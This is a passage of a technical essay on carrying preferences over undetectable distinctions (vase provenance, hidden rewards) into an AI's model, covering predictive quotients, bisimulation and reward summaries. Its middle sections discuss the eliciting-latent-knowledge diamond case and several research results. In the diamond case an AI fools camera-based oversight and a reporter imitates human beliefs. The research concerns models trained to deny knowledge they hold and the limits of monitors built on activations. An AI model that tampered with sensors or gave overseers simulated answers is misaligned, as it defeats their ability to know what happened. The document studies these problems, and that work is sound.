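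The common refinement solves this by putting two situations in the same class only if both observers do. Its classes are the overlaps between one observer's classes and the other's, so here each pot gets its own class and both utility functions can be defined on these classes. It is the coarsest partition that refines both observers' partitions, because each class of any such partition must lie inside one of the person's classes and one of the AI's, and therefore inside their overlap. The common refinement can have many more classes than either observer's partition. If each observer has a thousand classes, it may need a million.

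### Pooling observers and improving instruments

The four pots A, B, C and D form six pairs. The person cannot tell A from B or C from D, and the AI cannot tell A from C or B from D. If they share their results, they can distinguish all six pairs. Adding an observer can never make a detectable difference undetectable, since the group still has all its earlier observations.

Sometimes a group can tell apart situations that the common refinement merges. Suppose a sealed machine contains a record of whether a vase is an original. Tomorrow it will toss a coin and show the person a 1 for heads or a 0 for tails. It will show the AI the same digit if the vase is an original and the other digit if it is a replica. Each expects a 1 with probability ½ whether the vase is an original or a replica, so each merges the two cases today. But if they compare digits tomorrow, they will know which it is, because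 the information is only in the correlation between the digits, as with the one-time pad.

This example works only if the person and the AI both assume they can't compare digits when they work out their separate quotients. If the person could ask the AI what it saw, an honest answer would give her another observation, and her quotient would then separate the two cases.

New instruments add observations in the same way. Friedl, Ward and colleagues give the example of Neptune in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent for an agent if the agent has no direct access to it when making a decision. Neptune was latent until Galle saw it, but it was always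 detectable because its gravity affected the orbit of Uranus.

A predictive quotient takes into account every action an observer could take, including building a telescope. A distinction that a future instrument will reveal is therefore already detectable for anyone who could use that instrument. As people wait for better instruments, they have reason to call fewer distinctions undetectable. People can also lose evidence while they wait. For example, a museum might have a better spectrometer in a century but no archive to compare its results with.

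### Whose observations should count

Anyone who wants to remove undetectable distinctions from a utility function must first decide whose observations count. The table shows the four preferences from the beginning under three standards, assuming that the replica is traceless.

| Preference | Can the person who has it detect the difference? | Can anyone detect it from now on? | Could someone in the right place and time have detected it? |
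|---|---|---|---|
| That the vase is the original | No | No | Yes, by following the vase from the potter's workshop |
| That the colony flourishes | No | Yes, the colonists | Yes |
| That the daughter is happy | No | Yes, the daughter | Yes |
| That the dying woman forgave her brother | No | No | Yes, the woman herself |

Counting only one person's observations discards all four preferences. It also makes a father's reason to care about his daughter depend on whether he can get news of her, which few people would accept.

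Counting everyone's future observations preserves concern for the colonists and the daughter. "Everyone" can't mean only humans, or the suffering of an animal that no human visits would not count. The colonists' observations have to count even though no one could ever combine them with the senders'.

The widest standard preserves all four preferences, so it gives the collector no reason to accept the replica. A critic of the collector therefore needs the middle standard, and has to explain why it counts future observers but not past ones. The middle standard counts the colonists' observations even though they can't inform the senders' choice, so the critic can't exclude past observers just because they can no longer inform anyone's choice.

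The mathematics doesn't settle which observers to use, because it produces a partition for whichever ones someone specifies. Tying value to the instruments those observers happen to have also has the odd result that inventing a spectrometer could give the collector a reason to prefer one vase to another, although neither vase had changed.

### Translating with only some observables in common

Agents with different senses can still use the translatability theorem for natural latents, since they need to agree about only two observables. If a person and an AI can both read a museum's archive entry for a vase and the vase's certificate, the theorem applies to the vase's provenance, even if one sees shapes and the other measures isotopes.

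The guarantee does not extend to everything else they think about, and the theorem guarantees nothing if they share no observables. For example, the person may have no variable from which anyone could work out the AI's distinction between river and quarry clay, because she doesn't need one to explain the two documents. The AI may also have nothing that corresponds to the person's idea of a graceful shape.

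Private evidence causes a further difficulty. Suppose the AI's measurements show that the vase is a replica. The AI now expects both documents to contain the word "replica", while the person still gives "original" a probability of 0.75. They no longer agree about the documents, so the theorem does not apply to their current beliefs. They could apply it to their probabilities from before the measurements, if the AI still has its earlier model.

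Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make concepts that survive a change of theory. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory's latent variables fully explain the connection between those parts, then an old concept that is a natural latent over the two parts can be computed from the new variables. Such a concept can therefore still be translated after a better instrument adds new distinctions.

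### A diamond on camera

Sometimes an AI can distinguish two situations that look the same to a person who cares a lot about the difference. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

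Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture. The people would see a diamond either way. But to predict the video correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so its internal calculation contains what the people want to know, which is whether the real diamond is still there.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every camera, and the owners would still have an AI that was searching for ways to fool them. The researchers would rather train a "reporter", an addition to the AI that uses its internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

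"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes for simplicity that the AI and the human each use a network of variables linked by probabilities. The AI might have a variable for what is at every point in space, while the human has one for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The AI's variable captures every distinction the human's does and more, so the human's variable is a function of the AI's. An honest reporter, which the report calls a direct translator, would apply that function.

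Training could instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, such as the first two rows here:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
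| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, but only the direct translator lets the owner distinguish situations that they otherwise couldn't. The human simulator's answers depend only on what the owner could already see, so they are the same for any two situations the owner can't tell apart.

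Friedl and colleagues proved a general version of this problem. Suppose the people who grade an AI's answers make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method can produce any AI that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the graders instead of an honest one. The problem is worse if the graders make mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, because honest answers then score lower than simulated ones.

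The theorem doesn't show that a simulator is the likely result, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal calculations instead of only grading its answers. It also assumes that the people and the AI use the same variables. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model.

They also point out that an AI may know more than a person who receives the same data. In their example, a drone sends its operator all its laser measurements, which the drone's AI can interpret but the operator can't. A predictive quotient treats those measurements as observations, so the operator's classes are in principle as fine as the AI's, but the operator needs the AI's help to use them.

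### Reading knowledge from a model

Language models can contain knowledge that they don't report. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an early test in which researchers trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could often still recover the correct answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying any knowledge of it. For example, one model tailored its replies to a female user. Auditors discovered such secrets most effectively by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

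Other researchers try to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training language models on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a pair of language models instead. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. AI auditors with these descriptions investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than auditors using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

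A description can be good enough for reconstruction and still contain false claims, any one of which could matter to the owner of the diamond. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions make false claims about the text a model has processed, at a rate that does not fall with training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the descriptions could help a monitor pick out the true account of an activation. The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons against fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims. Guessing would give 50%.

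Later work has reduced the problem but not solved it. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) changed the training to model the whole range of activations that fit a description. This kept the descriptions useful and limited the growth of unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved results on several tests, including one for bringing out latent knowledge, but found that longer training can worsen results on some of them.

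Activation oracles have similar weaknesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might reconstruct the text that the model was processing and answer from that alone. Like the human simulator, it would then reveal only what a person could learn by reading the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that, on safety tasks, about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that an oracle can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations, so the owner can't treat the absence of a report of tampering as evidence that there was none.

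Researchers can score these methods when they have planted the secret or can check the claim against the text. The owner in the last row of the diamond table has no such check.

### Do models learn the same categories?

Translation would be easier if capable systems tended to sort the world in the same way. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, whether they learn from text, images or something else.

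Recent evidence for it comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each of many words, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a single rotation to match one model's directions to another's, using 1,446 words that did not include "elephant" or "dog". With this rotation, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a model trained only on text and added it to the image data inside a second model that was processing a photograph of a dog. The second model then reported an elephant. Similar transfers worked with image classifiers that had never processed text.

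Other studies suggest that the agreement is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original evidence, which came from 1,024 captioned images. For each image, a vision model picks the ten most similar images, a language model picks the ten most similar captions, and the score is the share of picks that match. The score was 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to choose from, but only 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

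With few pictures to choose from, both models may pick any other car as the closest match to a car. With millions, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Both ways of sorting cars are sensible, but neither is a finer version of the other. When Koepke and colleagues compared larger neighbourhoods, set at 1% of the collection whatever its size, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organize the details differently, and that longer captions narrow the gap but don't close it.

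Measures of similarity can also exaggerate convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairs to see how high models would score by chance, and found that larger models scored higher even when there was nothing to match. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, though the models still tended to agree about which items were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that this agreement is also coarse, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is 1%. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models scored 0.864 for similarity to each other, while trained ones scored 0.612 on the same measure, so some of the similarity comes from shared architecture.

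Chance and architecture are less likely to explain Murphy and Brostow's elephant result. They used a similarity measure corrected for chance, which fell to 0.002 when they shuffled the words, and their transfers changed what the second model reported. But "elephant" and "dog" are broad categories, so the two models could still disagree about details.

A person and an AI may therefore both have a category for vases and still divide the vases differently. The models in these studies learned mostly from photographs, recordings and text that people had made, so the studies are weak evidence about a system that learns from isotope measurements. The collector's distinction is finer still, because it separates two vases that match in every detail. If nothing in the training data depends on which vase the potter made, even perfect convergence gives no reason to expect a model to represent the difference.

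## Keeping an undetectable distinction in a translated utility function

The collector's preference depends on the difference between an original and a replica, which the new model may not contain. If it doesn't, the utility function varies within a class of the new model, and whoever translates the preference has to decide how to handle that variation.

### Four options

The museum visitor valued an original at 10 intact and 1 broken, and a replica at 4 and 0, but the predictive summary recorded only whether the vase was intact. The visitor has four options:

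- Drop the distinction, for example by valuing every intact vase at 10 and every broken one at 1.
- Average over it, which gives 8.5 for intact and 0.75 for broken if the chance of an original is 0.75.
- Enlarge the summary so that it also records how likely the vase is to be an original.
- Leave the utility function on the full model and use the summary only for forecasts.

Averaging works well as long as nothing the visitor does affects the vase's provenance. Suppose a case costs 8 and would keep the vase from breaking. Saving the vase is worth 7.75 under both the averages and the full model, so the case is too expensive. Someone who had dropped the distinction would value saving the vase at 9 and buy the case.

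### A guard who leaves no record

Averaging goes wrong when an action changes the chance that the vase is an original. Suppose a curator with the visitor's values has an original on display, and a thief may come in overnight and swap it for a replica that no one could ever detect. The curator can guard the front door, which makes a swap less likely, but she still won't know whether the thief got in at the back. Losing sleep lowers her utility by 0.5. Her own memory will be the only record of whether she stood guard.

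| | Chance that the intact vase is the original | Expected value of the vase | Value after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.75 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Guard | 0.95 | 9.7 | 9.2 |

Standing guard gains her 1.2 and loses her 0.5, so she should do it. But her forecasts for everything she will ever observe are the same after either night, so the two histories belong to one causal state. If that state has the value v, staying in bed scores v and standing guard scores v − 0.5. Staying in bed scores higher whatever v is, so choosing a better average would not help.

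An average based on past practice can also be out of date. If the curator has stood guard on half of all nights, the average is 9.1, but once she stops, the vase's expected value is only 8.5. If she relies on the old average, she might wrongly conclude that she can have 9.1 without losing any sleep.

When Kosoy replaces a hidden reward with its expected value, that value depends on everything the agent has done and seen, so it is a mistake to average over the whole causal state. For the curator, the expected value would be 9.7 after a night on guard and 8.5 otherwise.

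### Why expected utility can vary within a causal state

The same problem can arise whenever a utility function depends on an undetectable distinction. Let s be a full situation, including the parts the agent can't see. The agent's forecasts and expected utility are both averages over the possible situations:

P(observations | h, actions) = Σ P(s | h) × P(observations | s, actions)

E[U | h] = Σ P(s | h) × U(s)

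Suppose situations s₁ and s₂ give the same probabilities for all future observations but have different utilities. Take two histories that differ only in that the first makes s₁ more likely by δ and s₂ less likely by δ. All the forecasts are the same, so the histories share a causal state, but their expected utilities differ by

δ × [U(s₁) − U(s₂)]

For the guard, this is 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2. Expected utility therefore varies within the causal state, so no function of the causal state can equal it. Averaging is safe if the probabilities of the merged situations are the same for every history in a class, as they were when the visitor was deciding whether to buy the case.

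In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato (2021) prove a similar result with an extreme example. An agent makes the same observation at every step, so all its forecasts are certain and never change. Its actions can still move the world between hidden states with different rewards.

They also work out when forecasts are enough to calculate rewards. A test is a sequence of future actions together with observations that might follow them. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of such tests exactly when the reward in each hidden state is the same weighted sum of that state's own test probabilities. The museum's sealed letter meets this condition. With its 0.001 chance of being read to the visitor, the value of an intact vase is

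4 + 6,000 × P(hearing "original")

This gives 10 for an original and 4 for a replica, but no weight could separate them if the letter burned.

Baisero and Amato show how much damage averaging can do in a standard test problem. A robot moves along a corridor with five cells. It earns a reward for picking up a load at one end when empty, and another for dropping the load at the other end. It can't sense whether it is carrying anything, though it could work this out by remembering which end it visited last. Because carrying a load changes none of the robot's observations, a predictive model merges the ten hidden states in pairs, leaving five.

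The closest approximation to the true rewards gives each pair its average, which is 0.5 at either end whether or not the robot is loaded. Under these averaged rewards, the best plan is to go to one end and stay there. That plan scored 9.1 by the averaged rewards but 0.6 by the true ones. By the true rewards, moving at random scored 1.2, and the correct plan, going back and forth, scored 4.5.

Baisero and Amato examined 63 test problems and found eight whose rewards a predictive model could not represent exactly. They could compute the best plans for six of these, and in five of the six the approximate rewards led to a worse plan.

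### A summary that preserves prediction and utility

A summary can avoid this problem without containing the whole model. Suppose utility is a sum of rewards, one for each step, which the agent need not be able to see. Let q be any sequence of future actions and observations, and let P(q | h) be the probability of its observations if the agent takes its actions after history h. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent when, for every q and every next action z,

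P(q | h) = P(q | h′)

E[reward | h, q, z] = E[reward | h′, q, z]

The second condition applies only to sequences that can occur. The first condition alone defines causal states. With both conditions, the classes form the coarsest summary that preserves prediction and expected utility. Any other summary that preserves them must let the agent calculate these quantities from the class alone, so two histories in the same class of that summary must agree on every quantity. They are therefore equivalent under this definition too.

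For an intact vase, this summary has to include p, the probability that the vase is an original, because the vase's expected value is 4 + 6p. The nights with a guard (p = 0.95) and without one (p = 0.75) are now in different classes. The summary can still leave out which kiln the vase came from if that is undetectable and the curator doesn't care about it.

An agent loses nothing by choosing its actions from such a summary. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call a summary an information state if the agent can update it step by step and it gives both the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of its own next value. The best strategy based on an information state does as well as the best strategy based on the complete history.

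The agent's full set of probabilities for the hidden states is always an information state, and using it corresponds to leaving the utility function on the full model. Sinha and Mahajan note that updating these probabilities takes a lot of computation and requires an accurate model of how the world works. The enlarged summary can be much smaller, but constructing it requires a model that includes provenance.

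Baisero and Amato repair predictive models in a similar way. Each entry in their enlarged summary is the probability of a sequence of events multiplied by the expected reward of an action taken after it. They include a dummy action that always has a reward of 1, so some entries are ordinary forecasts. The agent never observes its rewards, so it can't use them to discover the hidden state, unlike a visitor with a reward signal. In all six problems, plans made with this summary did as well as plans made with the hidden states.

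### Comparison with bisimulation

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used a related way to merge states, called bisimulation. Computer scientists developed it to compare processes, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to decision problems with rewards in 2003. Two states are bisimilar if every action has the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004, *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*).

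We can find the classes by starting with all states in one group and repeatedly splitting it. Suppose the curator gets no value from a vase while it is in a closed crate, but can unpack it. The four states are a crated original, a crated replica, a displayed original and a displayed replica.

1. Rewards separate the displayed original, worth 10, from the displayed replica, worth 4. The two crated vases stay together, because both are worth 0.
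2. Unpacking one crate leads to the displayed original, and unpacking the other leads to the displayed replica. The crated vases must therefore be in different classes too.

The second step shows why separating situations whose values differ now is not enough. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts from any grouping of states and finds the coarsest refinement that is consistent in this way. To preserve forecasts as well as rewards, one could start by separating states that differ in either.

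Ordinary bisimulation was designed for agents that can see which state they are in. It isn't meant to preserve forecasts, and it merges even visible differences if they never affect a reward. The table applies each rule to the curator's full model, assuming that she doesn't care about the colour of the glaze or the kiln.

| Difference between two vases | Predictive quotient | Bisimulation | Summary for both |
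|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the glaze, which she can see | Keeps | Merges | Keeps |
| Provenance, which is undetectable | Merges | Keeps | Keeps |
| Kiln, which is undetectable | Merges | Merges | Merges |

In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup extend bisimulation to agents that can't see the full state. One of their definitions, which comes close to the last column, treats two sets of beliefs as equivalent exactly when they give the same probabilities for every sequence of rewards and observations. They compare the whole distribution of rewards because some people may care about features such as its variance. By that standard, a vase worth 8.5 for certain differs from one with a 0.75 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.25 chance of being worth 4, although the averages are equal.

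Under a test of exact equality, even a tiny difference in reward keeps two states apart. Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance between states that combines the differences in their rewards and in where they lead. The distance is zero only for bisimilar states, and it limits how much the best achievable values of two states can differ. Someone with little memory could merge states that are close together. This would erase a difference in provenance worth 0.001 but keep one worth 6, however hard either was to detect.

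### Rewards that depend on remembered history

Kosoy describes another way to keep some undetectable distinctions. An instrumental reward depends only on the instrumental state μ, which is how the world would respond to the agent from now on. A *semi-instrumental* reward R(h, μ) also depends on the agent's history h. The morning after the curator's choice, μ is the same whether or not she stood guard, but R can be 9.7 if she did and 8.5 if she didn't.

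For any fixed history, the reward must still be continuous and affine in μ, so an experiment can estimate it. The curator could check that the vase is intact and then consult her memory. Kosoy points out that this works only while the agent remembers its history. An agent that forgets may never be able to estimate the reward again.

This kind of reward suits a collector who has kept his vase in sight since the potter made it. It is less useful for passing on a preference about an event nobody remembers. The farmer's descendant can assign her history the expected value of −30, which is all she needs for her own choices. But a historian with different evidence would need the original values of −100 and 0 to calculate a new average, and could not recover them from −30.

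Kosoy's main worry is that semi-instrumental rewards are too flexible. For any strategy, one can define a reward of 1 whenever the agent's latest action is the one the strategy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The strategy is then optimal for that reward, even if it consists of driving a robot into a wall all day. So we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximizes some reward of this kind. For this reason, Kosoy suggests that instrumental rewards are a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

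This is a serious problem for anyone inferring an agent's values from its behaviour, but it matters less when someone has already stated the values. Under the curator's four numbers, staying in bed is a mistake, so not every strategy is optimal. She can also use her history only as evidence about the vase, by setting each history's reward to the expected value of those four numbers. Standing guard then earns a higher reward only because it makes the vase more likely to be an original.

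### A summary that depends on what people value

Two people who predict alike can work out the same predictive quotient independently, but they lose this advantage when they enlarge the quotient to fit their values. Suppose Alice cares about provenance and Bob cares about which of two kilns fired the vase, and both facts are undetectable. The predictive quotient has two classes, intact and broken. Alice's summary and Bob's each split these into four, but in different ways, so a summary that serves them both needs eight. As more people add their concerns, the shared summary approaches the full model. A person who starts to care about something new must also go back to the full model, because the old summary may have merged states that differ in that respect.

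Brodu (2009), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, keeps the model separate from its user's values. In one example, a person decides whether to leave equipment outdoors. Leaving it out is worth 1 in sunshine and −2 in rain, and keeping it in is worth −1 in sunshine and 0 in rain. Brodu first finds the causal states, which are the same for everyone, and then merges those with the same best decision and expected payoff. Brodu remarks that two pasts with the same forecasts are equivalent for all practical purposes. This is true for the equipment's owner but not for the curator, whose payoff depends on something she will never observe.

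Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited resources should use them on a model that helps it plan, not on predicting every change in its surroundings. Such a model depends on the agent's values. That is reasonable for an agent with a fixed task, but a drawback for a translation between people with different values, who would first have to tell each other what they care about.

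### Labels that no test can check

Suppose Bob agrees to add Alice's distinction to his model. He now has two kinds of intact vase, X and Y, with identical forecasts, and must decide which kind Alice calls an original. If he chooses wrong, he will value replicas at 10 and originals at 4, and may help the thief. No observation of the vase will reveal the mistake, because swapping the labels changes no forecast. A class of ten states that no observation can tell apart would allow 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match the labels.

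This is the same permutation problem as with the mason's floor. It arises only when two states play exactly the same role, and states that look alike can still play different roles. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent's sensor gives the same reading at both inner places, but one step left leads to the left end only from the first. Kosoy makes a similar point about the robot that sorts gold and silver balls. The colour is only a label until the robot knows the laws that connect it with weight.

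Shared laws can also determine how to match undetectable states between two models. Alice's and Bob's models each have two kinds of intact vase and two kinds of broken vase, so there are four ways to match intact kinds with intact kinds and broken with broken. Two of these would have originals turn into replicas when they break. If both models include the law that breaking a vase doesn't change who made it, only the other two matches remain. Both models also give one kind of intact vase a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25, which leaves a single match. If the probabilities were equal, standing guard could identify the right match, because in both models it makes one kind more likely.

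This method depends on Alice and Bob agreeing on facts they can't test on this vase. If Bob thinks guards usually work for the thieves, he will match the labels the wrong way round. To correct him, Alice needs evidence from places where the difference is detectable. Suppose other museums put invisible marks on their originals and find that thieves swap 25% of unguarded vases but 5% of guarded ones. Alice and Bob can use this evidence to build a causal model of how guarding a vase affects the chance of a swap, then apply the model to a museum without marks.

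Forecasts for the unmarked museum could never have shown this, because they are the same with or without a guard. Brodu gives a more familiar example of how prediction differs from causation. Coughing and sneezing predict illness well, but they don't cause it. A weakness of the causal model is that it assumes thieves behave the same way in both kinds of museum, which may be false if they have learned which museums use marks.

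Matching labels through a shared history can be more reliable than matching them through a shared theory. If Alice and Bob were both present when the potter delivered her vases, they can agree that "original" means one of the vases she brought. They can match the labels at the time of the delivery, when anyone could see which vases those were, and then use the laws in their models to extend the match to later times. The same method would work for the mason's floor if both models included the day someone laid it. It also works for the colonists, because the people who launch the ship can already tell a living person from a dead one.

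The method has no starting point in Kosoy's example of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Someone who cares about the Monster can add a pleased state and a displeased state to a model, but a translator could not tell which was which from any past observation or known law.
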